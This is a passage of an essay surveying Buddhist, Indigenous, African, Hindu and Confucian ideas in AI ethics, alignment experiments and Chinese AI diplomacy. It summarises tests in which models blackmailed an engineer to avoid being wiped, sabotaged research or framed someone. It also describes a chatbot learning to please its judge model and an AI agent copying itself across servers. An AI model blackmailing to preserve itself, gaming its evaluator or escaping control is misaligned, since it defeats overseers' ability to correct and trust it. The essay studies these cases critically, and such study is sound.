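Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, starts from suffering instead of relationships. He set out his view in a 2020 book, *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*, and a 2021 article for MIT Technology Review. All sentient beings want to avoid pain, and the Buddha taught that an action is good if it leads to freedom from suffering. Hongladarom concludes that people should use an AI system only if it reduces suffering or promotes well-being for everyone it affects, not just its users. If the effects are unclear, those who want to use the system must show that it does no harm.

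Facebook's record in Myanmar shows why it matters to count everyone. In the 2010s, its software promoted posts that held people's attention, including posts that spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later criticised Facebook's role in spreading the hatred, and the company admitted it had not done enough. Many users presumably enjoyed what they read, so the software could have passed a test of user satisfaction, but it would have failed Hongladarom's test.

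He sets a demanding standard for machines. He thinks technical and ethical excellence belong together, so a self-driving car that steers perfectly but has no regard for pedestrians is not yet excellent. His ideal is "machine enlightenment", in which an AI would understand that it depends on everything else and would act with compassion. Present-day systems can at most behave as a compassionate being would, but that is probably enough to protect pedestrians.

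Hongladarom's demands on the makers are more practical. He thinks compassion takes practice, so designers should keep training themselves to want less suffering in the world and should plan specific steps by which a product will serve that aim. In earlier work on privacy, he traced violations to greed, anger and delusion, which Buddhists regard as the roots of wrongdoing. Facebook's engineers could harm the Rohingya without hating them, because a wish for more advertising revenue and ignorance of the country were enough. He also wants effective laws and independent courts to hold companies and governments accountable to the public.

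An instruction to reduce suffering could be very dangerous in a powerful machine. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a reason to kill everyone painlessly. A superintelligence with the same single goal might do so. Buddhists have a good reply, because their first precept forbids killing, and on their account suffering ends when craving ends, not when the body dies. But this means engineers could not just give a machine the Buddhist aim of reducing suffering. They would also need the precepts and a subtler idea of suffering than pain, since a companion chatbot, for example, might comfort a lonely man tonight and leave him more dependent on it next month.

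### Machines as kin

Hongladarom's concern covers beings that can suffer, but some Indigenous writers also ask what people owe to machines and to the stones and metals in them. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite start from a belief they find in many Indigenous traditions, that humans are neither the height nor the centre of creation. They ask whether kinship, which in these traditions can include animals, rivers and rocks, could also include AI. They hope people will treat AI systems with respect and reciprocity rather than as mere tools or slaves.

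The four writers draw on different peoples' ideas. Arista, a Hawaiian historian, plays on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, which suggests something that feeds people. She would treat AI as people ought to treat whatever nourishes them. Pechawis explains that the Cree language classes things as animate or inanimate in ways an English speaker would not expect. A record player is animate, but a record and a television are not, and some toys become animate when a child plays with them. A Cree speaker can therefore discuss which class an AI belongs to without first deciding whether it is conscious.

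Kite, drawing on Lakota thought, changes the question most. She argues that an AI is made of materials from the earth as well as code, so anyone who has a relationship with it also has one with the mines those materials came from. In her view, someone who speaks politely to a chatbot but ignores how companies mined the metal in its processors has misunderstood the relationship.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Lewis edited after two workshops in Honolulu, turns this into guidance. Its contributors came from communities in North America, the Pacific, Australia and New Zealand. They ask designers to work with particular communities, respect those communities' control over their data, and judge every layer of a system, from extracting its materials to returning them to the ground. A company that followed this guidance would have to take responsibility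 for its suppliers and its waste, which most AI safety tests leave out.

Kinship with machines is harder to defend than the duty to the land. A company could exploit it, since customers who regard a chatbot as a relative are less likely to cancel their subscription. Calling a machine kin could also make people reluctant to shut it down when it becomes dangerous. The four writers could answer that kinship imposes duties on both sides, and that families restrain relatives who threaten others. But a machine can't take on duties just because people include it in the family, and the essay doesn't explain how anyone would enforce those duties.

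Someone who doubts that stones have spirits can still accept the duty to the land, and object to poisoned rivers and to mining without the consent of the people who live there. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that projects presented as AI "for people" or "for good" often fail to address harms to Indigenous peoples, values and identities. A company may sincerely believe that its model benefits humanity without ever consulting the community next to the mine.

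### What African safety researchers worry about

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) discuss some of the same topics with almost no philosophy. The paper has more than twenty authors, many of them at African research institutes. They group risks as the international safety report of 2025 did, into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society, and they don't rank them.

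Their five-point plan still gives a good idea of their priorities. It starts with a policy approach that protects the rights of those most exposed to AI's social and economic harms, and includes an early warning system to detect fake content and the manipulation of public opinion, with tests in at least 25 African languages. The worry about fake content comes from experience. The paper reports that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray War, and that altered audio clips spread during Kenya's 2022 election.

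Other sections cover police use of facial recognition in Uganda, dependence on American and Chinese companies, and the loss of call-centre jobs to chatbots. The paper also describes the estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste that arrive at the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra. Most electronic waste is unrelated to AI, but demand for new chips adds to it. The paper makes the same point about materials as Kite, but supports it with figures and does not appeal to kinship.

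One heading in the paper mentions "loss of control", but the text beneath it discusses autonomous weapons, mercenaries, and armed groups that might capture military technology, not an AI that escapes its developers. Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition of the field, so they presumably don't dismiss it, but they give it very little space. They warn that a narrow focus on technical safety could cause governments to overlook social and economic harm. Giving priority to such harm is sensible for countries that already face it. But African countries also have reason to worry about a runaway system, since they would be no safer from one than other countries and would have less say in preventing it.

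African governments have done little on AI safety so far. Of 41 African countries in a global index, only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The continent has no AI safety institute, so the paper proposes one.

The paper bases its plan on human rights and does not mention ubuntu, although its first author knows the philosophy well. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, which the paper cites in a footnote, Segun (2024) argued that the drive to put AI into every part of life may conflict with two values common to nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics. Human rights were probably the better choice for a policy paper, because African states have signed treaties on them and courts can apply them.

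Official documents also say little about ubuntu. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, examined the five national AI strategies then available in English, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contained ideas associated with ubuntu, such as solidarity, and it didn't use the word. The African Union's 2024 strategy says that future ethical guidelines should "respect" values such as ubuntu, but doesn't explain what this would require.

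### Whose tradition is it?

Yilma doubts that ubuntu can serve as an African ethics of AI. Scholars link it mainly to southern Africa, which is only one region of the 55-member African Union. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned ubuntu, but the final one does not. Yilma also cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa as a sign that people there don't generally live by it. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* adds that outsiders who treat ubuntu as Africa's only idea miss other African thinkers, who have written about movement and encounters between peoples.

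Metz can answer part of this. He calls a value African if it has long been prominent in much of sub-Saharan Africa, and he doesn't claim that every African holds it or that nobody else does. People's failure to live by an ethic also doesn't refute it, just as human rights violations don't refute human rights. The same applies to Buddhism in Myanmar, where some monks encouraged hatred of the Rohingya. Their conduct is a reason not to assume that a Buddhist country will build compassionate machines, but it doesn't refute Hongladarom's argument.

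African feminists have criticised ubuntu from within the tradition. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can keep women subordinate. They also point out that the mines and waste sites that AI depends on often harm women who farm and care for families. Such criticism answers romantic accounts of ubuntu better than a defence of the tradition as it stands, because it shows people changing the tradition.

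The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Yilma asks how a developer would turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. Afrika Techno Policy finds that many papers describe a problem with AI, introduce ubuntu as the alternative and then stop. Metz and Amugongo's team go further, but Metz reaches definite conclusions by making ubuntu more like the moral theories that English-speaking philosophers already use. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz refuses to base morality on metaphysics but relies on metaphysical claims of his own. She suspects that he has ruled out only African metaphysics. Many African thinkers ground human dignity in a vital force that comes from God, and a version of ubuntu without it may be easier to adopt elsewhere but capture less of what they believe.

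### When the community and one of its members disagree

Amugongo and colleagues propose collective consent, which protects people from a company that targets them one by one. But if a village meeting agreed to share its clinic's records with a company training a medical AI, and a woman with HIV refused, collective consent could expose her to her neighbours.

The philosopher Anthony Oyowe thinks that defending human rights within a system that fundamentally prizes communal goods is like having one's cake and eating it. Molefe (2017) accepts the consequence that Oyowe fears and argues that duties to others take priority over rights. On this view, the woman's duty to help future patients might outweigh her wish for privacy.

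Metz replies that respect for community means respect for each person's capacity to take part in it, so the village may not simply override her. Mhlambi's version is also less collectivist than it sounds. In a passage that Sustainable Brands quotes, he defines relationality as "the acceptance of the individuality of others". Amugongo and colleagues would let patients control the reuse of their records, which comes close to giving the woman a veto over the reuse of hers.

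A veto covers her own file, but the company may still be able to infer her condition if her sister and her children share their records. Afrika Techno Policy considers this one of the areas where ubuntu contributes most, because data about one person reveals something about others and individual consent can't deal with that. The village needs a rule for shared information, and a duty of mutual care is a reasonable starting point, but the rule still has to specify who decides when the sisters disagree.

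### Is it care ethics again?

A sceptic could say that ubuntu is only Western care ethics with an African name. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) combine theories of relational autonomy from Western moral philosophy and ubuntu to rethink the principle of autonomy. Metz doesn't claim that all his arguments are original. He takes the case against framing an innocent man to calm a mob from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, and he grants that a Kantian could accept his points about dignity and self-sacrifice.

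He thinks group rights and duties to family may be harder for a Kantian to explain. Care ethicists can easily explain duties to family, but they have usually said less about the rights of whole peoples. *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* contrasts Western philosophers who write about relationships in AI with the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. The Western philosophers tend to assume that everyone involved has equal standing, while Birhane starts with communities that lack equal standing and that technology companies have harmed.

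Kinship with the land overlaps least with care ethics. Nel Noddings thought people can care for objects but have no ethical relationship with them, because objects cannot respond. Kite thinks people do have an ethical relationship with the stones in a computer.

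## Can ideas from these traditions be built into AI systems?

Metz and Hongladarom describe how a machine ought to behave, but engineers still have to make it behave that way. For language models, they mostly use three techniques. The simplest is prompting, which means adding instructions to the text the model receives before it answers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples the engineers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

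Researchers who have tried to build Buddhist or Hindu ideas into AI systems report that the systems behave better. But almost any sensible instruction about harm will improve a model that had none. To find out whether these ideas themselves help, researchers would need a control condition in which the same model gets an equally long instruction to be kind and careful that draws on neither tradition.

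### The values a model starts with

One reason to try is that language models may already reflect some cultures' values more than others'. In a 2024 article in PNAS Nexus, Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models questions from international values surveys and compared their answers with those of people around the world. All five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

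Tao's team then told the models to answer as an average person from a given country. With the three newest models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to local ones for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. That is a large effect for a one-sentence instruction, but it didn't work for the rest, and most users never think to add such an instruction.

The lean can affect people's writing as well as survey answers. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally familiar subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles.

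Giving a model a role may also change its stated values more than its actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares models' stated values with the actions they choose across cultural and social scenarios. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the best result was 0.653, from GPT-4o mini.

All these models are several generations old, so the results show that the problem existed but not how large it is in late 2026. Average survey answers are also a poor stand-in for a philosophy. Many people in China have never read Mencius, so a model that imitates the average person there does not necessarily reflect his ideas.

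### Buddhist instructions

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, start from the philosophy instead. They doubt that people can control a superintelligence with rules imposed from outside, and they propose four Buddhist ideas that could shape how it sees the world:

- **Mindfulness:** the system keeps watching its own reasoning, so that it notices when it has picked up a harmful goal along the way.
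- **Emptiness:** it treats every goal, belief and value as provisional and dependent on context.
- **Non-duality:** it draws no sharp line between itself and others, and so has less reason to compete with them.
- **Boundless care:** it wants all beings to flourish and has no favourites.

The team suggests several ways to build these in. Engineers could design new kinds of model around them, reward a model for reasoning that shows them, or write them into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

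The team tested only prompting. It gave GPT-4o 100 harmful requests from AILuminate, a standard safety test, and added one of six contemplative instructions or none. Another language model scored the answers on seven criteria. Answers scored significantly higher with most of the six instructions than with none, and the instruction that combined the ideas did especially well on requests about self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech.

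Because the baseline was an unmodified prompt, the gain could have come from Buddhism, from any mention of ethics, or from asking the model to reflect before it answers. One of the six instructions, "prior relaxation", comes fairly close to a control. It takes its name from statistics and tells the model to loosen its assumptions, which is roughly what the emptiness instruction does in Buddhist terms. If the two did equally well, the Buddhist content would not be what caused the gain, even though Buddhism inspired the prompts.

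Another good test would compare two traditions. Boundless care extends to everyone equally, while Mencius's graded love is stronger for those closest to us. Researchers could give each principle to a different model and ask both whether a care robot should leave the widow it looks after to help two needier neighbours. If both models gave the same answer, the choice of principle would have made no difference in this case.

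Of these ideas, emptiness adds the most to an instruction to be kind. A kind machine might still defend its goals against anyone who tried to change them, while a machine that held its goals lightly might let people correct it. It would also be closer to the desireless mind that Zhao hoped for when he warned against giving AI human values. But a machine that holds everything lightly may treat the rule against killing the same way. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on boundless care to prevent this, so the system has to hold care more firmly than its other values, and they don't explain how it would know to make that exception. Buddhists have long known this danger, and Nagarjuna, the Indian philosopher most closely associated with emptiness, compared misunderstanding it to picking up a snake by the wrong end.

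Non-duality has a more technical counterpart. Laukkonen and colleagues cite experiments in which engineers fine-tuned language models to make the models' internal activity more similar when processing text about themselves and text about others. The models then deceived people less. These experiments provide better evidence than the prompts because they changed the models' internal workings, but the engineers took the idea from neuroscience research on empathy rather than from Buddhism. A weak boundary between self and other could also do harm in a powerful system, because a system that doesn't distinguish its goals from ours may not check what ours are.

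### Dharma as a reward

Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, used reinforcement learning to train a medical chatbot on principles from Hindu ethics, mainly *ahimsa* (non-violence) and *dharma* (the duty of one's role). Madan used a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and about 6,000 invented patient questions. The model wrote six answers to each question. Google's Gemini scored them for ahimsa, dharma and helpfulness, and the training program combined the scores into one reward.

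Madan also wrote explicit rules in code. If an answer strayed far from medical topics, a rule cancelled the whole reward, however kind or useful the answer was. In principle, a hospital could keep such rules running after training and change them within minutes, for example when a regulator restricts advice on antibiotics.

Another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged the chatbot on 100 difficult medical scenarios.

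| Score (0 to 1) | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma | 0.564 | 0.964 | +70.9% |
| Ahimsa | 0.772 | 0.812 | +5.2% |
| Helpfulness | 0.595 | 0.551 | −7.4% |
| Combined | 0.636 | 0.795 | +25.0% |

The large gain is in dharma, which here means staying on medical topics. Asked about a persistent cough and a phone plan, the original model ended up giving financial advice, while the trained one discussed the cough and politely declined the rest. Serious departures from the subject fell from 34% of answers to 4%. This is useful in a medical product, but a company could ask for the same behavior in a one-line instruction that doesn't use the concept of dharma.

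The gain in non-violence was much smaller, and it depended on which model judged the answers. Gemini, which had scored the answers during training, put it at 19.5%, nearly four times Claude's figure. The chatbot had probably learned, in part, to give answers that Gemini scores highly. Madan also gives two different accounts of how much each principle counted. In one, ahimsa has the largest weight, at 40%, but the published combined scores match only if dharma counted for 40% and ahimsa for 30%. That weighting favours the principle that improved most. With those two weights swapped, the combined gain would be about 19%.

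Madan tested which parts of the system mattered. A version trained without the coded rules scored only 1.4% lower than a typical full version, and one trained without Gemini's scores for the principles lost 5.9%. But both versions kept the Hindu framing. Nobody trained a version on "do no harm" and "stick to medicine", which would have shown whether that framing affected the results.

Madan might have drawn more from the tradition by using its hard cases. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, one of Madan's sources, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight because he would have to kill his relatives. Krishna tells him that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. That advice fits a chatbot that won't discuss phone plans because they are outside its role. But Arjuna's duty conflicts with non-violence, and a chatbot can face a mild version of the same conflict. Suppose a diabetic woman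 can't afford insulin and asks how to appeal against her insurer's decision. Because the appeal is a legal matter, the chatbot's duty under Madan's rules is to decline, although declining may hurt her. ArGen uses a set of weights to handle this kind of conflict, which the *Gita* explores over eighteen chapters.

Madan says he grew up with these ideas in India but has no academic training in them, and he presents the chatbot as a proof of concept, not an authoritative account of dharma. He suggests that engineers could use the same method for ubuntu or for Confucian *ren*, which a tutoring program might learn as a patient and encouraging tone. Non-Confucian schools want patient tutors too, so this would again turn a demanding virtue into something generic.

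### Did Wang Yangming help train Claude?

The boldest claim for a Chinese philosopher's influence appears in *Alternative AI Philosophy* (Xie, 2026), an article on Daoism and education. Xie writes that the philosopher Harvey Lederman built Wang Yangming's idea of "genuine knowledge" into the design and training of Anthropic's Claude, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5, and that Claude has since done very well on tests of misaligned agents. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails, as well as answering questions.

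Wang taught that knowledge and action are one, so someone who says he knows he should look after his parents but doesn't do it does not yet know it. The sources Xie cites don't show that engineers used this idea to stop a machine from misbehaving. One is Lederman's 2022 article about Wang, which appeared before Anthropic had released Claude. The other is Anthropic's report on the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer version of that report in *Teaching Claude Why*, and their account of the method credits neither Wang nor Lederman. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), Lederman announced that he was joining Anthropic around the start of July 2026, two months after the report and long after Haiku 4.5. He could have advised the company earlier, but Xie gives no evidence of it.

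The experiments themselves are still the best available on how to teach a model ethics. In one test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Earlier models often threatened to expose the affair. In two other tests, the model had a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov's team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations. Bad behaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values before refusing. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, the AI faced no temptation and instead gave thoughtful advice to a user who described an ethical problem. Without the last step in preparing these conversations, in which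 Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

A follower of Wang could cite this result as support. The model learned to talk well about other people's dilemmas and then acted better in its own, as if real understanding carried action with it. But other Confucians could claim the result just as easily. Xunzi thought that people start out bad and need teachers to straighten them, as a carpenter steams and bends crooked wood. That sounds much more like fine-tuning than Wang's view that people are born with moral knowledge and have to uncover it.

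The details favour a plainer explanation. The team produced the examples that included moral reasoning by giving the AI a temporary instruction, which they removed before training. The version that worked best gave ordinary advice in ordinary English: admit uncertainty, work openly within society's rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles, mixed with many positive fictional stories, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. They compared examples with and without reasons and found that reasons matter, but they did not compare Wang's reasons with anyone else's.

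Haiku 4.5 is also an awkward choice for the first model with genuine knowledge, because it was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained directly on temptations resembling the test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did, so Wang would have said that it did not yet have genuine knowledge.

### Asking people to change as well

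These projects all try to fit a machine to values that people already have. Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who wanted developers to build safety into a superintelligence's "genes", argues in a 2025 paper with colleagues that humans and AI should adapt to each other over time. They call this co-alignment, and its aim is a lasting shared society.

In the outer part of Zeng's proposal, people keep the final decision, and automated tools help them check the system and correct it as human values change. In the inner part, the system develops a sense of itself, reflects on what it does, and learns to understand others well enough to feel something like empathy. It should then be able to tell good from evil and look after people without waiting for instructions. Zhao would strongly object to this inner part, because he wants to forbid self-awareness in AI.

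Zeng's group has tried out some of the inner part. Haibo Tong, Zeng and colleagues based an experiment on a well-known Chinese story about Sima Guang, an eleventh-century statesman who, as a boy, smashed a large vat of water to save a playmate who had fallen in. In the experiment, a simple simulated agent has a task of its own and normally avoids breaking things. The researchers gave it the ability to predict the results of its actions and how they would affect another agent, so that it could weigh a rescue against its task and the damage. The method comes from psychology and computer science, so an example such as a firefighter breaking a window would have worked as well.

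The group also does more conventional work, including a large collection of Chinese value rules for aligning language models. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, cites this collection. Such a collection can make a model's answers better reflect Chinese values, but it works in one direction only.

The two-way part distinguishes Zeng's idea from an instruction to be kind. It sounds Confucian, since parents and children, or rulers and ministers, shape each other through their roles. Nobody seems to have tested this part, and a test would be hard to design. If a town agreed with its AI adviser about everything after a year, the AI might have learned what the townspeople care about, or it might have persuaded them to stop caring. Measuring agreement would not separate these cases. Zeng gives people the final say, but a system much cleverer than they are could influence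 what they decide. A Confucian would add that a minister's duties include telling the ruler he is wrong, so two-way alignment needs people who are willing and able to tell the AI when it is wrong.

### Can a practice become a set of rules?

Someone who has long practiced meditation, or worked at being a good son, may think all these projects miss the point of self-cultivation. Xie, following the historian Russell Kirkland, describes Daoism as what Daoists do rather than as a fixed doctrine. The *Daodejing* says that the student of learning gains something every day, while the student of the Dao loses something every day. Machine training consists almost entirely of gaining. A developer who extracts four principles from Buddhism and puts them in a prompt has kept only what can be written down, and most Buddhists would say that practicing the principles is harder than reading them.

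The designers accept much of this. Madan says turning such ideas into code always simplifies them. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that goodness comes from learning to see differently, not from rigid rules, so they want to change how a system models the world. They also worry that companies will call a product "mindful" just to sell it, and suggest independent checks like those for organic food.

The designers' main reply is that a machine may not need inner experience to get the benefit. If it detects its own harmful goals and drops them, people are safer, whether or not it has any inner life. For safety this is a strong answer. The widow whose robot has to decide what to do about her heart pills needs it to behave well, not to be enlightened. But if only behaviour counts, an instruction to be careful that produces the same behaviour is just as good, so the designers have to show that their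 tradition produces something better.

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the team that shapes Claude's character, gives a different reply in Valentine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026). She says developers should at least teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". She describes Claude's constitution as an attempt to explain to Claude its position and what matters, so that Claude can use its own judgement in difficult cases. Kutasov's results support her, since examples with reasons worked far better than examples alone. Parents and teachers also begin with words, and people don't usually conclude from this that a child's later kindness is only a set of rules.

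The comparison with a child is weaker where practice matters most. A son who is short with his mother feels ashamed, apologises and tries again the next day, and over the years this changes him. A model has no such family relationship, and a company decides what it practises and when it stops. Askell also says that models need to be very responsive to human oversight for now. A Confucian teacher would understand this, since Confucius said that he set his heart on learning at fifteen but could not follow his heart's desires without overstepping the line until he was seventy.

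## How do governments use these traditions in AI diplomacy?

One can roughly test whether a philosophical tradition affects what a government promises in a diplomatic declaration by deleting the words drawn from that tradition and checking whether the promises change. In most official AI documents they stay the same, although the traditions make more difference in some African and UN texts.

### Harmony and a shared future

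Zeng Yi led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed the principles the same day. Researchers rather than ministers wrote them, but the academy is state-backed. One of the fifteen principles, "Harmony and Cooperation", calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race", based on a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis".

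Three days earlier the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had adopted its own AI principles. Under both lists, AI should be fair, transparent, safe, accountable, and good for people and the environment. Only the OECD list includes respect for democratic values, and only the Beijing list encourages research into the risks of superintelligence. Neither difference has much to do with harmony. Avoiding a race doesn't either, since cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety was already one of the Asilomar principles, which a mostly Western group of researchers drew up in California in 2017.

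Harmony has a classical source in the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle from about the fourth century BCE, where it means more than cooperation. The minister Yan Ying compares it to a soup, which needs vinegar, salt and plums as well as water. He says that when a ruler approves of a plan, a good minister points out what is wrong with it, and that a minister who only agrees is like a cook who seasons water with water. An AI principle based on this idea would protect people who object to a project, perhaps by giving them a hearing before launch, but the Beijing principles include no such protection.

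The Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* followed in June 2019. The first of its eight principles is *hexie youhao* (harmony and friendliness). The word "harmony" then faded from the main AI documents. It is missing from the English text of the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which set out China's position for other governments, and from the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

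The Initiative mentions "a community with a shared future for mankind" once. The 2025 plan, which deals with data centres, energy use and technical standards, doesn't use the phrase. The phrase is modern, although it sounds ancient. Xi Jinping has promoted it since 2013, and its word for "community", *gongtongti*, is the one Chinese speakers use for the former European Community.

The white paper *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), from China's State Council Information Office, links the phrase to several sayings from the *Analects*, including the rule against doing to others what you don't want done to yourself and the advice not to shoot at roosting birds. It also credits the Communist Party, ancient Greek philosophers and ubuntu, and quotes a German proverb about teamwork. These sources are so varied that using the phrase hardly commits anyone to a distinctively Confucian policy.

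| Wording | Where it appears | Source of the words | What goes if they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Beijing principles, 2019 | Chinese classics | Nothing specific |
| Shared future, or common destiny | Beijing principles, 2019; Initiative, 2023 | Modern Party language | Nothing specific |
| People-centred | Initiative, 2023; Xi's speech, 2026 | The *Guanzi*, an ancient work on statecraft | Little, as the OECD also wants "human-centred" AI |
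| Equal rights for countries of any social system | Initiative, 2023 | Modern international law and diplomacy | A central demand |
| AI always under human control | Initiative, 2023; Xi's speech, 2026 | Modern AI policy | A central safety commitment |

The phrase "people-centred" is hard to reconcile with the view that non-anthropocentrism guides Chinese policy. Its classical source also fits poorly with the white paper's promise that China will never seek hegemony. In the *Guanzi*, a ruler who wants to become a hegemon or a king starts by treating the people as the root. Presumably few diplomats have the passage in mind.

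The demands China presses hardest have little basis in the classics. In the Initiative, China asks that all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop AI. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", a description that fits American controls on chip exports. The white paper traces sovereign equality to the Peace of Westphalia, the European settlement of 1648. Imperial China rarely treated neighbouring states as equals, and Zhao's tianxia would limit sovereign equality.

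China has also signed a strongly worded safety statement that contains no Chinese philosophy. Two weeks after publishing the Initiative, it joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Initiative had mentioned only "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges".

Other Asian governments often don't invoke classical texts in their AI diplomacy. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process while it chaired the G7 in 2023. The countries that support the process, known as the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, have a voluntary plan for 2026 to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", including workshops that Japan and Thailand help to lead. Both countries have long Buddhist traditions, but the wording of that aim is not distinctively Buddhist.

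### The new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and Brazil is another founder, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). According to the ministry's summary, the treaty follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims for beneficial, safe and fair AI. The summary doesn't mention harmony or a shared future.

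At a press conference the next day, 17 July, the ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, nevertheless called the organisation "yet another example" of China's efforts to build a community with a shared future, according to the ministry's record. A country can apparently join without endorsing the phrase, and China can still present the new member as a sign that the phrase is gaining acceptance.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed next, according to the ministry's account of a group meeting on 31 July. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that by 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said China would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. It is therefore too early to say whether the organisation will set rules.

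Xi opened that July's World AI Conference with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He told the delegates that a single string cannot make music and that the wise adapt to changes. The second saying comes from a record of an 81 BCE debate about state monopolies. His hope that people will appreciate and share the beauty of each civilisation seems to echo a motto that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong coined in 1990.

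The speech's concrete promises and its statements on AI safety do not depend on Confucian thought. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. The system is called MAZU, like the goddess who protects Chinese sailors, and this name may be the package's clearest link to tradition. Xi also said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

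### Confucius on rogue agents

Some state-backed events apply Confucian thought directly to AI. The Nishan Forum on World Civilizations met on 28 and 29 September 2026 near Qufu, the traditional birthplace of Confucius, with hundreds of guests. The main account in English is Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026). Xinhua is state media, and it describes the forum as a platform for implementing the Global Civilization Initiative, one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy programmes. Xinhua had little reason to quote anyone who thought Confucius was irrelevant, so the article is poor evidence of the range of opinion at the forum.

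Dimitra Amarantidou, who teaches at Shandong University's institute for Confucian studies, said that Confucius cannot tell us how to regulate AI agents that turn rogue. But she thinks he can help people "reformulate the question" and ask what it means to be human. His answer focuses on *ren*, or humaneness, which she takes as a reminder to keep humans at the centre.

Asking what it means to be human is more useful before an AI agent is deployed than after it has copied itself onto servers in three countries, when the question won't help anyone find the copies. Suppose an interior ministry is deciding whether AI agents should rule on asylum claims. An engineer would compare error rates. A Confucian could ask whether someone who decides another person's future ought to meet them and answer for the decision, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. That question adds to the debate because it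 draws on Confucian ideas about roles and relationships, whereas the OECD already starts from the general principle of keeping humans at the centre.

Other speakers' arguments depended little on Confucian thought. Xue Lan said that fragmented institutions, diverging approaches among the major countries and too little safety governance were holding back global rules on AI. Eduardo Daniel Oviedo, an Argentine scholar of international relations, said that the shared-future idea and China's other foreign-policy initiatives all have "certain connections" with Confucian thought. They probably do, but such a loose connection can't show whether Confucian thought guided the policies or officials added it afterwards.

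### The reply to Amodei

Two weeks before the forum, China's Foreign Ministry had responded to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Castillo and Chan (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, that Amodei thought Chinese leadership in AI would put America and everyone else in "grave danger", but also said a slowdown would require China's cooperation.

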